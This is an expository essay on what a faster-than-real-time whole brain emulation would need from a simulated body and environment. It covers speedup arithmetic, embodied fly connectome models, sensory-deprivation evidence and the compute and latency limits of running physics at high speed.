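# Simulating a body, senses and surroundings for a brain emulation that runs faster than real time

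## What a fast emulation needs besides a brain

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal is to scan a preserved brain in fine detail and build the model from the scan. The term comes from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) uses "simulation" for a model that copies only outward results and "emulation" for one that copies the internal causes that produce them.

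Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but would most likely invent a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

No one has emulated a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, meaningful progress is so far confined to small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and work on mice and humans is still at the proof-of-concept stage. Even if engineers had an emulated human brain and could run it at any speed they chose, it would still need a body, senses and surroundings.

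### Speedup and the two kinds of time

Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". The speedup, written s, measures that difference: it is the number of subjective seconds that pass for the emulation in one second of physical time. Subjective time is time as the emulated brain lives through it. In practice it is the amount of brain activity the computer has worked through, measured by how long a biological brain would take over the same activity. Calendar time is what a clock in the physical world measures. The conversion is a multiplication:

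subjective time = s × calendar time

Speedups of 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 cover the range most writers have in mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls the 1,000-fold speedup "kilo-em" and expects it to be the typical speed in an economy of emulations.

| Calendar time | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 second (a fast human reaction) | 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 28 hours |
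| 1 second (a pause in conversation) | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month (30 days) | 10 months | 82 years | 82,000 years |

At s = 10 the outside world is slow but still usable. A one-second delay before each reply feels like ten seconds to the emulation, which is tiresome, but people who corresponded by post put up with far longer waits. At 1,000 an overnight delivery takes more than a year of the emulation's time, and a month-long experiment takes about 80 years. At a million, a colleague's one-second pause for breath lasts more than 11 days.

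The same speedups also let an emulation finish work in less calendar time. A subjective working day of eight hours takes 48 minutes at s = 10, 29 seconds at s = 1,000 and 29 milliseconds at s = 1,000,000. Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an emulation with a speedup of 10,000 could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage). The arithmetic is sound, since eight hours multiplied by a million is a little over 900 years. But reading and writing are about the most favourable examples, because they need almost nothing from the outside world once the books are loaded. A thesis in experimental biology would still take months of calendar time, because running the emulation faster does not make cells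 grow faster.

### The loop of brain, body and environment

*Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter on embodiment in neuroscience, points out that all input to the brain comes through sense organs and all its effects go out through muscles and other actuators. Movement also determines what the animal senses next. Turning the head changes the view, and the changed view guides the next turn. This cycle, in which the brain moves the body and the resulting changes in sensation feed back to the brain, is called a closed loop.

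A body's physical properties help produce its movement. The essay describes a dead trout that undulates in a current and surges upstream towards a rock as if it were swimming skilfully. Its flexible body and the eddies behind the rock produce this motion without any neural activity. A program that replaced the fish's body with a list of muscle commands would leave this effect out, and the simulated body would respond wrongly to a brain used to the real one.

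Sandberg and Bostrom divide a fully virtual emulation into three linked programs. The brain emulator turns incoming nerve signals into outgoing ones. The body simulator converts the outgoing signals into muscle contractions or movements, tracks the body's internal state, and produces the sensory signals sent back to the brain. The environment simulator maintains the surroundings and computes how they respond. In their alternative design, a robot or a biological body with a nerve interface replaces the simulated body, and the physical world replaces the simulated surroundings.

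A short test run could do without most of this, but over longer periods the brain itself suffers. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill for the finding that sensory or motor deprivation appears to produce intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Those are subjective days, so at s = 1,000, a fault that cut off the senses for five minutes of calendar time would put the emulation through about three and a half days of deprivation.

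Working loops exist for very small brains. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes one that joins a model of about 140,000 fruit fly neurons to a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Each round has four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes how activity spreads through the network.
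3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and converts their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "walk forward".
4. The body moves, and the movement changes what it senses in the next round.

The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom off simulated dust, and eats. Eon Systems acknowledges that its team chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, say, turning speed, and that separately trained controllers control the walking. It also says that the visual input has little influence on behaviour so far, and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely absent.

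Lifelike movement is weak evidence that the brain model is right. In an experiment described in *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), Tuthill and three colleagues at the University of Washington connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly because the trained network made up for a brain from the wrong animal. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wave of online demonstrations of fly wiring diagrams playing video games. Most of those with published code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and Mineault thinks running such a loop in an intact wiring diagram is still a research problem. A human emulation would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale,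 even before it was sped up.

### Three clocks

A running emulation involves three clocks. The brain's clock measures how much brain activity the computer has simulated. The simulated world's clock measures how far the physics program has advanced the limbs, sounds and falling objects. The physical world's clock measures real time in the computer room.

The brain's clock and the simulated world's clock are both numbers in software, so engineers can set them to advance together. The Eon fly's software, for example, calculates the brain's response to the latest sensations, advances the body simulation by 15 milliseconds, exchanges signals between the two, and repeats. Neither program needs to track real time. A computer twice as fast would run the same steps in half the time, and suspending the machine for an hour between two exchanges would not change the fly's behaviour.

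To run that loop at s = 1,000, however, the computer would have to finish each round, brain and body together, in 15 microseconds of physical time. At s = 1,000,000 it would have 15 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 4.5 metres. Eon Systems warns that exchanging signals every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and exchanging them more often would shorten these deadlines further.

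When the physics program misses its deadline, the operators can pause the brain until the simulated world catches up, which keeps the loop between them intact but loses part of the speedup. Or they can let the brain run on, in which case the emulation's own arm seems to move too slowly and dropped cups seem to fall too slowly. For anything longer than a moment, holding the brain back looks like the better choice. The whole system can therefore run no faster than the highest speedup at which the simulated body and environment can keep up, called the world speed limit, v. If the brain could run at 1,000 times real time and its world only at 50, the emulation would run at 50 times real time.

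The physical world does not speed up with an emulation, so a fast emulation would see physical events in slow motion. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches through a video camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. In the passage, which Tomasik (2011) quotes in *Sentience and clock speed*, the emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while the mug is still falling. A mug dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, or seven and a half subjective minutes, which is a short time for those tasks. In Bostrom's later version, in *Superintelligence*, a teacup sinks towards the carpet for several hours at a speedup of 10,000, though a one-metre drop would last about 75 subjective minutes. Both examples overstate how long the fall would seem, but this does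 not affect the main point.

Bostrom suggested two partial remedies, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his book. A fast mind might be very small, or it might live in a virtual world. In a virtual world, a dropped cup seems to the emulation to fall at normal speed, because the cup is software too. This works until the emulation needs something the software does not contain, such as an answer from a person, a measurement or a new machine part.

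### Adequate and convincing worlds

How good the simulated body and surroundings must be depends on their purpose, and Sandberg and Bostrom set two standards, adequate and convincing. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act. A convincing body feels nearly or wholly indistinguishable from the original. Adequate surroundings provide enough input to activate the brain and let it interact, so that observers can evaluate its state and function. Convincing surroundings provide signals that the emulation can't, or can barely, distinguish from those of the real world.

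Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that game engines and online worlds such as *Second Life* could already provide adequate surroundings for testing and development, even though they offered only sight and sound. For a roundworm, simplified fluid mechanics might be enough, perhaps with chemical gradients for the animal to follow. A convincing world would require much more, but it need not be accurate in every detail. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people overlook a change of 20 per cent in an object's length when they are not attending to it, and 3 per cent when they are. A designer can therefore save a good deal of computing by simulating things less precisely when nobody is looking at them closely.

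They expected convincing surroundings to matter perhaps only for the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals, who might adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining or understimulating. This is less reassuring at a large speedup, because the long term that matters for well-being is subjective. At s = 1,000, one calendar week contains 19 subjective years, so a team that switched on an emulation in a bare test room on Monday, planning to improve the room the next week, would leave a person there for almost two decades. Running fast therefore strengthens the case for convincing surroundings while leaving less physical time to compute each moment. Pausing the emulation between tests would avoid the harm but give up the speed.

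### The case the roadmap left open

Sandberg and Bostrom state that the estimates in their environment chapter assume the emulation runs in real time. If the emulation runs slower, the environment slows down by the same factor and its computing demands fall in proportion. The chapter gives no rule for faster emulations.

Stopping there was reasonable in 2008. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* surveyed neural simulations, most of which ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and predicted that early emulations would run slower than real time if computing power proved scarce.

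Reversing their rule, so that the demands are multiplied by s, gives a fair measure of throughput, the total work per second. For s = 1,000, their several hundred trillion operations per second for a convincing environment become several hundred quadrillion. Adding processors can usually supply that throughput, but it doesn't reliably reduce latency, the delay between an action and its result in one running simulation. A falling cup's position in the next instant depends on its position in this one, so a second computer can't simply start on the later part of the fall. The rule is safe for slowing an emulation down because that eases both demands, whereas speeding it up tightens both.

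A simulated world that keeps pace with the brain still doesn't guarantee a useful speedup. If half of a project's original duration has to pass at physical speed, even a brain running a million times faster cannot finish the project in less than half the original time. Which part of the system first stops the speedup from being useful, and at what speedup does that happen?

Engineers have to choose a virtual body for the emulation, connect it to the brain, run physics and senses fast enough, and provide company that a fast mind can talk to. If the emulation does physical work, it also has to wait for machines with real mass and experiments with fixed durations. Any calculation of how much of the speedup is left has to include those delays.

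## Choosing the body and connecting it to the brain

A virtual body could be a full copy of a human one, down to the gut bacteria, or little more than a camera, a microphone and a voice. How simple designers can make it depends on what a human brain does when its usual signals from the body stop. In the 1950s, psychologists tested a mild version of this by leaving students in a cubicle for days with almost nothing to see, hear or touch. More recently, researchers have studied brain recordings from children after surgeons disconnected a large part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, from the rest of the brain and the body.

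### Days with nothing to look at

Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University in Montreal published the first of the cubicle experiments in 1954. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, people who watch an unchanging radar screen for hours often miss a new blip, and Heron paid students $20 a day to help find out why.

*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) extended the experiment with essentially the same set-up. Each student lay on a bed in a small cubicle lined with white cloth, under a lamp that stayed on day and night. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes, cotton gloves and long cardboard cuffs reduced touch, and the hum of fans and an air conditioner covered outside noise. Students took off the cuffs for meals and trips to the toilet but kept the mask on. Doane isolated 13 male students this way for three to six days each, except that two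 spent most of the time in total darkness, and gave the same vision tests to 13 other people who were not isolated.

According to Doane, students in the 1954 experiment became confused and worse at solving problems, both in the cubicle and just after leaving it, and many hallucinated. In *The pathology of boredom*, Heron (1957) also reports childish emotional responses, disturbed vision and altered brain waves.

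Other laboratories did not always get such strong results. Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, sorted the published experiments into two groups, and only the group that included McGill's had marked disturbances. Doane also told the students beforehand to report any "visual images", which may have led some to expect them. The cubicle took away company and exercise as well as things to look at. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a monotonous world can disturb a healthy brain within days, but weak evidence about how often this happens or which deprivation was responsible.

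The students had plenty of light and noise, but neither varied much. Doane proposed that normal perception depends on sensory input that keeps changing in a patterned way, and that hallucinations can follow when the changes stop. Samson (1966) noted that strong, unpatterned light or sound seemed to do more harm than darkness and silence, except in extreme experiments such as John Lilly's, in which people floated in water. This may be because receptors in the eye and ear fire more on their own when nothing stimulates them, so the brain still receives some irregular activity.

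If that is right, an emulation built one sense at a time should probably have realistic resting activity in each sensory nerve until the sense organ is ready. A living eye still sends signals in a dark room, so a simulated optic nerve that carries only zeros does not reproduce darkness. Samson's explanation is tentative, but following it would take very little work.

The students also kept nearly all of their bodily functions and sensations. They breathed, got hungry, ate, felt their own weight and could move their arms, so their troubles are more likely to understate than overstate what a brain with no body would suffer. At s = 1,000,000, six subjective days pass in about half a second, which is too fast for a human operator to step in. Software would have to monitor the sensory channels and pause the brain as soon as one failed.

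### Cortex without the rest of the brain

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, isolates brain tissue more drastically. Surgeons cut the connections between the diseased cortex and the rest of the brain but leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had this surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the side and back of one hemisphere in the other three. Clinicians had recorded each child's waking brain waves through 19 scalp electrodes, up to a year before the operation and between seven months and almost three years after it.

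The researchers measured the strength of slow waves, between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, and the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of a brain signal falls as frequency rises. Power is roughly proportional to f^k, where f is the frequency and k is the spectral exponent. The exponent is negative, and it becomes more negative in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when slow activity dominates.

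After surgery, slow waves grew stronger and the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the average exponent there lay between those of N2 sleep and N3, the deepest stage. The opposite hemisphere stayed close to normal wakefulness. So part of each child's brain showed activity much like deep sleep while the child was awake, and still did years later.

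The slow waves were smaller and longer than in natural sleep, and the short bursts called sleep spindles were missing. Colombo and colleagues take the results as provisional support for the view that the isolated tissue has reduced awareness or none, but they warn that people are sometimes conscious despite strong slow waves. Activity in the diseased cortex was also already somewhat slower than on the healthy side before surgery.

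The operation cuts the cortex off from much more than the body, so it doesn't show that every brain without a body falls asleep. The isolated cortex also loses the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and the brainstem systems that keep the cortex awake. Colombo and colleagues attribute most of the slowing to this loss. The healthy hemisphere also lost its links to the other side, but it kept its input from the thalamus and brainstem and did not slow significantly.

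These children are a poor guide to how a whole-brain emulation would behave without a body, because the emulation would include the thalamus and brainstem. Their cases are much more relevant to what might happen if a team emulated only the cortex to save work. The most important case here is a complete brain, including the brainstem, that receives no input from a body, and no patient can provide an example of it.

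### Would any working vat be a body?

The philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive neuroscientist Diego Cosmelli came at the problem from the other end. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011) they took the old thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a vat and treated it as a design problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The vat must keep the brain alive, which means supplying fuel and oxygen and removing waste at rates that follow the brain's changing activity.
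2. It must deliver to the nerves the signals that a body in a world would deliver.
3. The brain is active all the time, and its outgoing signals would normally change both its blood supply and what it senses next. The vat must therefore respond to those signals continuously.
4. Equipment that does all this is doing the work of a body. Any vat that worked would be a substitute body, and the brain on its own is not enough for experience.

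Sandberg and Bostrom seem to take the opposite view. They say an early emulation needs neither all the original senses nor a body that feels natural, and that simulated bodies matter only as far as they keep the brain working, though embodiment becomes important over longer periods. But even their "adequate" body receives commands, moves and sends back the results, so Thompson and Cosmelli could reasonably call it a substitute body. The remaining dispute is over how detailed the substitute has to be.

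Part of the first step is unnecessary for an emulation. A simulated neuron doesn't die when simulated oxygen runs out, unless a programmer has written that in, and the computer's electricity supply need not follow the brain's activity. But oxygen and sugar levels also act as signals. For example, brainstem cells change the rate of breathing in response to carbon dioxide in the blood, so an emulation has to give them a simulated carbon dioxide level that rises and falls realistically. The second and third steps apply to software as much as to a tank of fluid.

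The argument therefore makes a good case that an emulation needs some body in a closed loop, but it does not establish that the body must be faithful. Engineers can test this directly by saving an emulation's state, running it once with a detailed model of an organ and once with a crude one, and comparing the results. Because neural activity is noisy, two runs will drift apart even with the same organ model. If the crude model makes no more difference than the noise does, it is good enough for that purpose and that length of time. An adequate body will probably pass this test in short trials, but whether it would pass over years of subjective life is unknown.

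### The parts list

Most of the entries below follow Sandberg and Bostrom's chapters on the body and the senses, or an interview that Sandberg gave to Gizmodo.

| Part | What the brain needs from it | What designers can probably simplify |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton and muscles | Force, weight and momentum that respond to nerve signals | Rigid bones, and muscles drawn as lines of pull |
| Touch, heat and pain | Pressure, vibration and temperature where skin meets an object | One temperature per object, and no pain from inflammation |
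| Position sense | The stretch of every muscle and tendon | Very little |
| Balance | Rotation of the head and the direction of gravity | Fluid flow in the inner ear, which simple equations describe |
| Breathing | Blood gases and the stretch of the lungs | Air flow and gas exchange |
| Blood chemistry and hormones | Levels of the substances that reach the brain | The organs that produce them |
| Hunger | Blood sugar, appetite hormones, a full or empty stomach | Digestion |
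| Sleep | Light and dark, rest, a body that can lie down | Most of the body's part, but not the brain's |

Designers can build on existing models of bones and muscles. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom cited a model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 independent directions of movement, driven by simulated muscles. However, many body models replay recorded movements, and an emulation needs muscles that produce force in response to nerve signals. In Örjan Ekeberg's simulation of a cat's hind legs, for instance, the force depends on the nerve signal, the muscle's length and how fast that length is changing. The simulation must also include momentum, since Sandberg expects that a virtual body without it would move too quickly to control.

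Some senses can be simulated with short cuts. The folds of the outer ear change a sound according to its direction, and a program can apply the same change without simulating the ear. Taste needs only a handful of receptor types, but eating also involves smell and texture, so a convincing meal might require quite detailed physics inside the mouth. For vision, the body needs eyes that the brain can move, not just pictures sent straight to the visual cortex, because, Sandberg says, people see by darting their eyes from point to point.

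Leaving out an arm or a leg is a riskier way to save work. Doane's thesis cites a survey of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93 per cent of the patients still felt the missing part, often in a particular position and sometimes in pain. A smaller report, on 24 children, found no phantoms in those who had lost a limb before the age of six. If an adult's emulation were given only a head and hands, it would presumably still feel the rest of its body, in positions nobody had chosen. Adding parts is awkward too. Sandberg compares extra arms to a phantom limb in reverse and expects the emulation would need a lot of practice to use them.

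The inner organs are better candidates for simplification. Sandberg would leave out the spleen and most of the mechanics of the intestine, and hair and fingernails don't need to grow. But some organs affect how a person feels. Sandberg's example is butterflies in the stomach, which are part of being nervous. Fear would feel different without them. A designer can keep the nerve signals from the stomach without simulating the stomach itself.

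Simulating blood chemistry means tracking many substances, but the calculations are fairly easy. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of small molecules in the human body at 2,000 to 2,500. The levels of most of them change over seconds or longer, while nerve signals change within milliseconds. Sandberg says the harder task is finding out what makes the body produce more or less of each hormone. Gut bacteria pose the same problem, because researchers suspect that they influence mood and anxiety, but nobody yet knows which of them an emulation could do without.

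### Keeping the body on the brain's clock

A body process that exchanges signals with the brain has to speed up by the same factor as the brain. Suppose blood sugar peaks 45 minutes after a meal. If the programmers left that delay in physical time, an emulation at s = 1,000 would experience the peak about a month after eating. If they speed up the process to match the brain, the peak comes 2.7 seconds after the meal in physical time, which the emulation experiences as the usual 45 minutes.

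The same goes for the rest of the body. A heart that beats 60 times per subjective minute has to beat 1,000 times per physical second at s = 1,000, and a day and night have to pass in 86 seconds. At s = 1,000,000, they have to pass in 86 milliseconds. The lighting must speed up too, because if the emulation's window showed the real sky at s = 1,000, a 12-hour night would last 500 subjective days.

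Some slow bodily processes are better left out of the simulation. A simulated body that aged normally at s = 1,000 would go from birth to old age in a calendar month, and there is no obvious reason to simulate worn joints or clogged arteries. But connections between neurons also form and disappear over days and months, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this remodelling is probably important for learning. Freezing it to keep the brain young could stop the emulation from forming lasting memories.

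Designers could switch off hunger by holding blood sugar and appetite hormones at the levels of someone who has just eaten. Sandberg suspects that constantly perfect levels would feel different, and jokes about an uploaded person who restores the after-meal sugar peak because it goes better with the simulated effects of alcohol. The person could try both because the levels are set in software.

Sleep is harder to remove, because the need for it arises mainly in the brain. A chemical called adenosine builds up during waking hours and makes people tired. A programmer could prevent the buildup, but that might take away the tiredness without replacing whatever else sleep does. At s = 1,000, an emulation that slept eight hours in every 24 would get only about 667 waking hours per hour of real time. Abolishing sleep would add as much waking time as raising s from 1,000 to 1,500. Until someone has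 shown that an emulated brain stays healthy without sleep, a faster computer looks like the safer way to gain that time.

### How Eon connected its fly

Once the body is designed, its sensors and muscles have to exchange signals with the right neurons. Eon Systems' simulated fruit fly, which the company described in March 2026, shows that this involves many decisions even for an insect.

The brain model uses what neuroscientists call leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each one has a voltage V that incoming signals push up or down and that leaks back towards a resting value. In its simplest form the rule is

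τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + I

where I is the combined input and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and resets. The fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, supplies roughly 50 million connections between the neurons. It does not directly record whether a connection excites or inhibits, so the modellers infer that from the chemical each neuron probably releases. A second published model, covering 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, predicts how the eyes' circuits respond to the scene, and the program copies that activity into the matching neurons of the brain model.

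The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates its joint movements, forces and contacts with the ground. The links from the body's senses to the brain model are fairly direct. When simulated dust lands on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the activity spreads through the brain model to neurons that set off grooming.

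There are far fewer links from the brain to the body than from the senses to the brain. Two types of descending neuron, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, another, oDN1, controls forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then turn commands such as "faster" or "left" into joint movements.

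Because Eon's engineers set these links by hand, the result is hard to interpret. If they doubled the number that converts the firing of DNa02 into turning, the virtual fly would turn twice as sharply with the same brain. A sharp turn towards food might therefore reflect the engineers' choice more than the fly's wiring. Eon suggests recording from these neurons in living flies to measure how their firing relates to movement.

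Another choice is how often the brain and body exchange signals. The exchanges come every 15 milliseconds, and between them the body acts on the last command it received. That may be often enough for walking and grooming, but a flying fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, so three wingbeats would fit between exchanges.

Eon acknowledges much of this. It says the model neurons ignore the branching shape of real ones and most of the variety in their electrical behaviour, that the body cannot yet perform an escape, and that the results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The publicity made the bolder claim that the company had "uploaded" a fly brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agrees that the fly is not a full copy and says he might prefer to call it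 a digital twin or an embodied model.

The same article says that Eon joined the parts using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a neural network by trial and error. Eon's own account mentions only hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that Eon had not published enough detail to show whether its model is any more accurate than a random network.

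### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Tuthill and colleagues shared Turaga's doubt, which led them to build the "digital sphinx", a hybrid that connects a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body. The worm has 302 neurons, fewer than the motor neurons that control a fly's legs. The team fed 148 readings of the angles and speeds of the fly's joints and trunk into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They left the worm's own connections unchanged. They trained only an artificial network between the worm's motor neurons and the 42 motors in the fly's legs, until the legs moved like those of real flies.

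It is easier to see why this produced a realistic walk if one writes the whole system as a chain:

movement = D(B(E(x)))

Here x stands for the body's sensor readings, E for the connection into the brain, B for the brain model and D for the connection out to the muscles. Comparing the simulated movement with that of a real fly tests only the complete chain. If D is flexible enough, training can make it produce good walking from many different brains B, including a worm's. The body also contributes, because each step sends rhythmic signals into the worm's neurons, making their activity rise and fall in time with the legs whether or not the wiring has anything to do with walking.

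Tuthill and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have done as well as the worm's, but they did not run that comparison, and a reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked them to. The comparison matters because worms also move rhythmically, by wriggling. Two of the reviewers pointed out that the trained network might have picked up a real rhythm in the worm's wiring and adapted it for legs, in which case the connectome did contribute to the walking. One of them also suspected that a worm's connectome would be much harder to adapt to finding a route by sight. The sphinx is therefore a strong warning against judging a model by its walk, but a weaker one against judging it by behaviour that isn't rhythmic.

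Several tests would be harder to pass by accident:

- **Scramble the brain.** Shuffle the connections in the brain model, train the link to the muscles again with the same effort, and compare. If the scrambled brain walks just as well, the walking was no evidence for the wiring.
- **Freeze the links.** Fix the connections between brain and body, from anatomy if possible, then try behaviours that played no part in setting them. A faithful brain should manage some of these without retraining.
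- **Interfere with single neurons.** Silence or stimulate the same identified neuron in the model and in living animals. The changes in behaviour, and in the activity of other neurons, should match.

Scrambling the connectome takes little effort and mainly detects models that have learned nothing from it. Interfering with single neurons is the most demanding of the three tests, because a flexible link to the muscles cannot compensate for wrong predictions in cases it was not trained on.

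For a human emulation, experimenters could not silence neurons in the living original so freely. Sandberg and Bostrom mention recordings from a person's nerves and spinal cord as another source of evidence. Engineers could use these recordings to check the simulated body and replay them to different versions of the same emulation. They could also test the connection by giving the emulations of two people the same body and the same fixed connection to it. Each emulation should walk and write roughly as its original did. If both had the same handwriting, it would have come from the connection.

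### Where the brain model should end

Eon's model includes the fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord. Trained controllers do the nerve cord's job instead. A newer wiring diagram, published in *Nature* in June 2026, suggests that much of the control of movement lies in the nerve cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the diagram, which maps the brain and nerve cord of an adult female fly and identifies the muscles and organs that the neurons serve.

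The team behind the map simulated how signals would spread through it and estimated how strongly each neuron influences others. Most neurons that drive a muscle or organ receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Longer, weaker connections link these local loops. Rachel Wilson of Harvard University, one of the researchers, describes the brain's central regions as possible "supervisors" of the loops. If so, a controller trained to move the legs replaces some of the circuits that an emulation is meant to copy.

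These estimates come from anatomy, and researchers have found cases in flies and worms where anatomy does not match function. Wilson also says it is unknown whether human behaviour is organised in the same way. But there are separate reasons to include the spinal cord in a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that the cord learns and that its circuits for standing and stepping are flexible. An emulation without the person's own cord would lose those learned skills.

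A standard spinal cord, scanned once and supplied to everybody, might adapt to each new brain. Sandberg and Bostrom compare this to rehabilitation after a spinal injury and warn that it could take months of subjective time, with the simulated body more or less paralysed in the meantime. At s = 1,000, three subjective months take about two hours of calendar time, but the person would still live through all three months.

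Copying the cord, by comparison, would add almost nothing to the scanning or the computing, because it contains about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the number in the brain. It therefore makes sense to put the boundary at the muscles and sense organs, with all the nervous tissue on the brain's side. Engineers would then have far more nerve fibres to connect, but they could check many of the links one at a time by measuring how hard a muscle pulls for a given signal or how a patch of skin responds to pressure.

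## Running physics and senses at the emulation's speed

The brain emulation includes all the nervous tissue, so the body and environment programs have to supply everything that reaches the muscles and sense organs: forces on the bones, pressure on the skin, light in the eyes and sound in the ears. These programs must also run s times faster than real time, which requires higher throughput and leaves less time for each calculation.

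### The total amount of computing

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom collected estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a body and its surroundings in real time. For detailed muscles, they started from a simulation of 30 arm muscles, made up of a million small tetrahedra, which took 240 seconds per frame on one processor. Scaling up to the body's roughly 600 muscles gave them around 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the processor performed three billion operations per second, the same numbers give about 430 teraflops at 30 frames per second.

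Generating photorealistic pictures at 30 a second would take an estimated 518 to 1,037 teraflops, using a method that follows light as it bounces around a scene. At 90 pictures a second, it would take three times as much computing power. For sound, solving the equations of vibrating air takes up to 16 teraflops in a cube two metres on a side. The computing power needed rises with the volume of air, so a living room of 50 cubic metres would need about 100 teraflops. Simulating the sense of balance takes almost no computing power.

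Their total for all the senses, several hundred teraflops, is less than the estimate for vision alone. They expected designers to save computation by drawing only what the retina can detect and by tracing sound along rays instead of simulating all the air in the room.

Simulating the brain takes far more computation than the 500 teraflops (5 × 10^14 operations per second) that the table assumes for the senses and surroundings. The roadmap estimates 10^18 operations per second for a model with simple spiking neurons, and 10^22 for one that tracks the electrical state of each part of each neuron.

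| Operations per second | Real time | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and surroundings | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Detailed muscles | 10^14 | 10^17 | 10^20 |
| Brain, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Brain, detailed electrical model | 10^22 | 10^25 | 10^28 |

Speeding up the emulation multiplies every row by the same factor, so the body and world together always need about 0.06 per cent as much computation as the less demanding brain model. With a much coarser brain model, which tracks groups of neurons and needs only about 10^15 operations per second, the body and world would need more than half as much computation as the brain. Few people expect a model that coarse to reproduce a particular person, so total computing power is probably not the main obstacle.

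### A deadline for every step

A physics program advances the world in small steps. It takes the current positions and speeds, works out which objects are touching, finds the forces that keep them from passing through each other, and moves everything forward by a short interval h. Then it starts again from the new positions. If h is in subjective seconds, the calendar time available for each step is

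h / s

A time step of one millisecond is reasonable for a human body. People feel vibrations of several hundred cycles a second when they run a finger over cloth, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that realistic touch may need updates in the kilohertz range. For vision, virtual-reality headsets commonly show 90 images a second.

| Task | Subjective interval | s = 10 | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
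| One physics step | 1 ms | 100 µs | 1 µs | 1 ns |
| One touch update | 1 ms | 100 µs | 1 µs | 1 ns |
| One image | 11 ms | 1.1 ms | 11 µs | 11 ns |
| Cycles of a 3 GHz processor per physics step | | 300,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

Three thousand cycles, or one microsecond, is only enough time to fetch about ten numbers in a row from a computer's main memory, at roughly 100 nanoseconds each. The program also has to find the contact forces by making a guess and improving it over several rounds. With ten rounds, each gets at most 300 cycles, even if the rest of the step took no time. At s = 1,000,000 the whole step has three cycles, which is less than the roughly four that a single multiplication typically takes.

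Extra processors can share the work within a step, but they can't start the next step early. In vision, for example, they can raise throughput without shortening the delay. At s = 1,000 an emulation needs 90,000 images per calendar second. A thousand graphics cards that each draw 90 images a second could supply them by taking turns. But each image would still take 11 milliseconds to draw, so after turning its head the emulation would wait 11 subjective seconds for the new view. To shorten that wait, the cards would have to divide up every image, each drawing a small patch.

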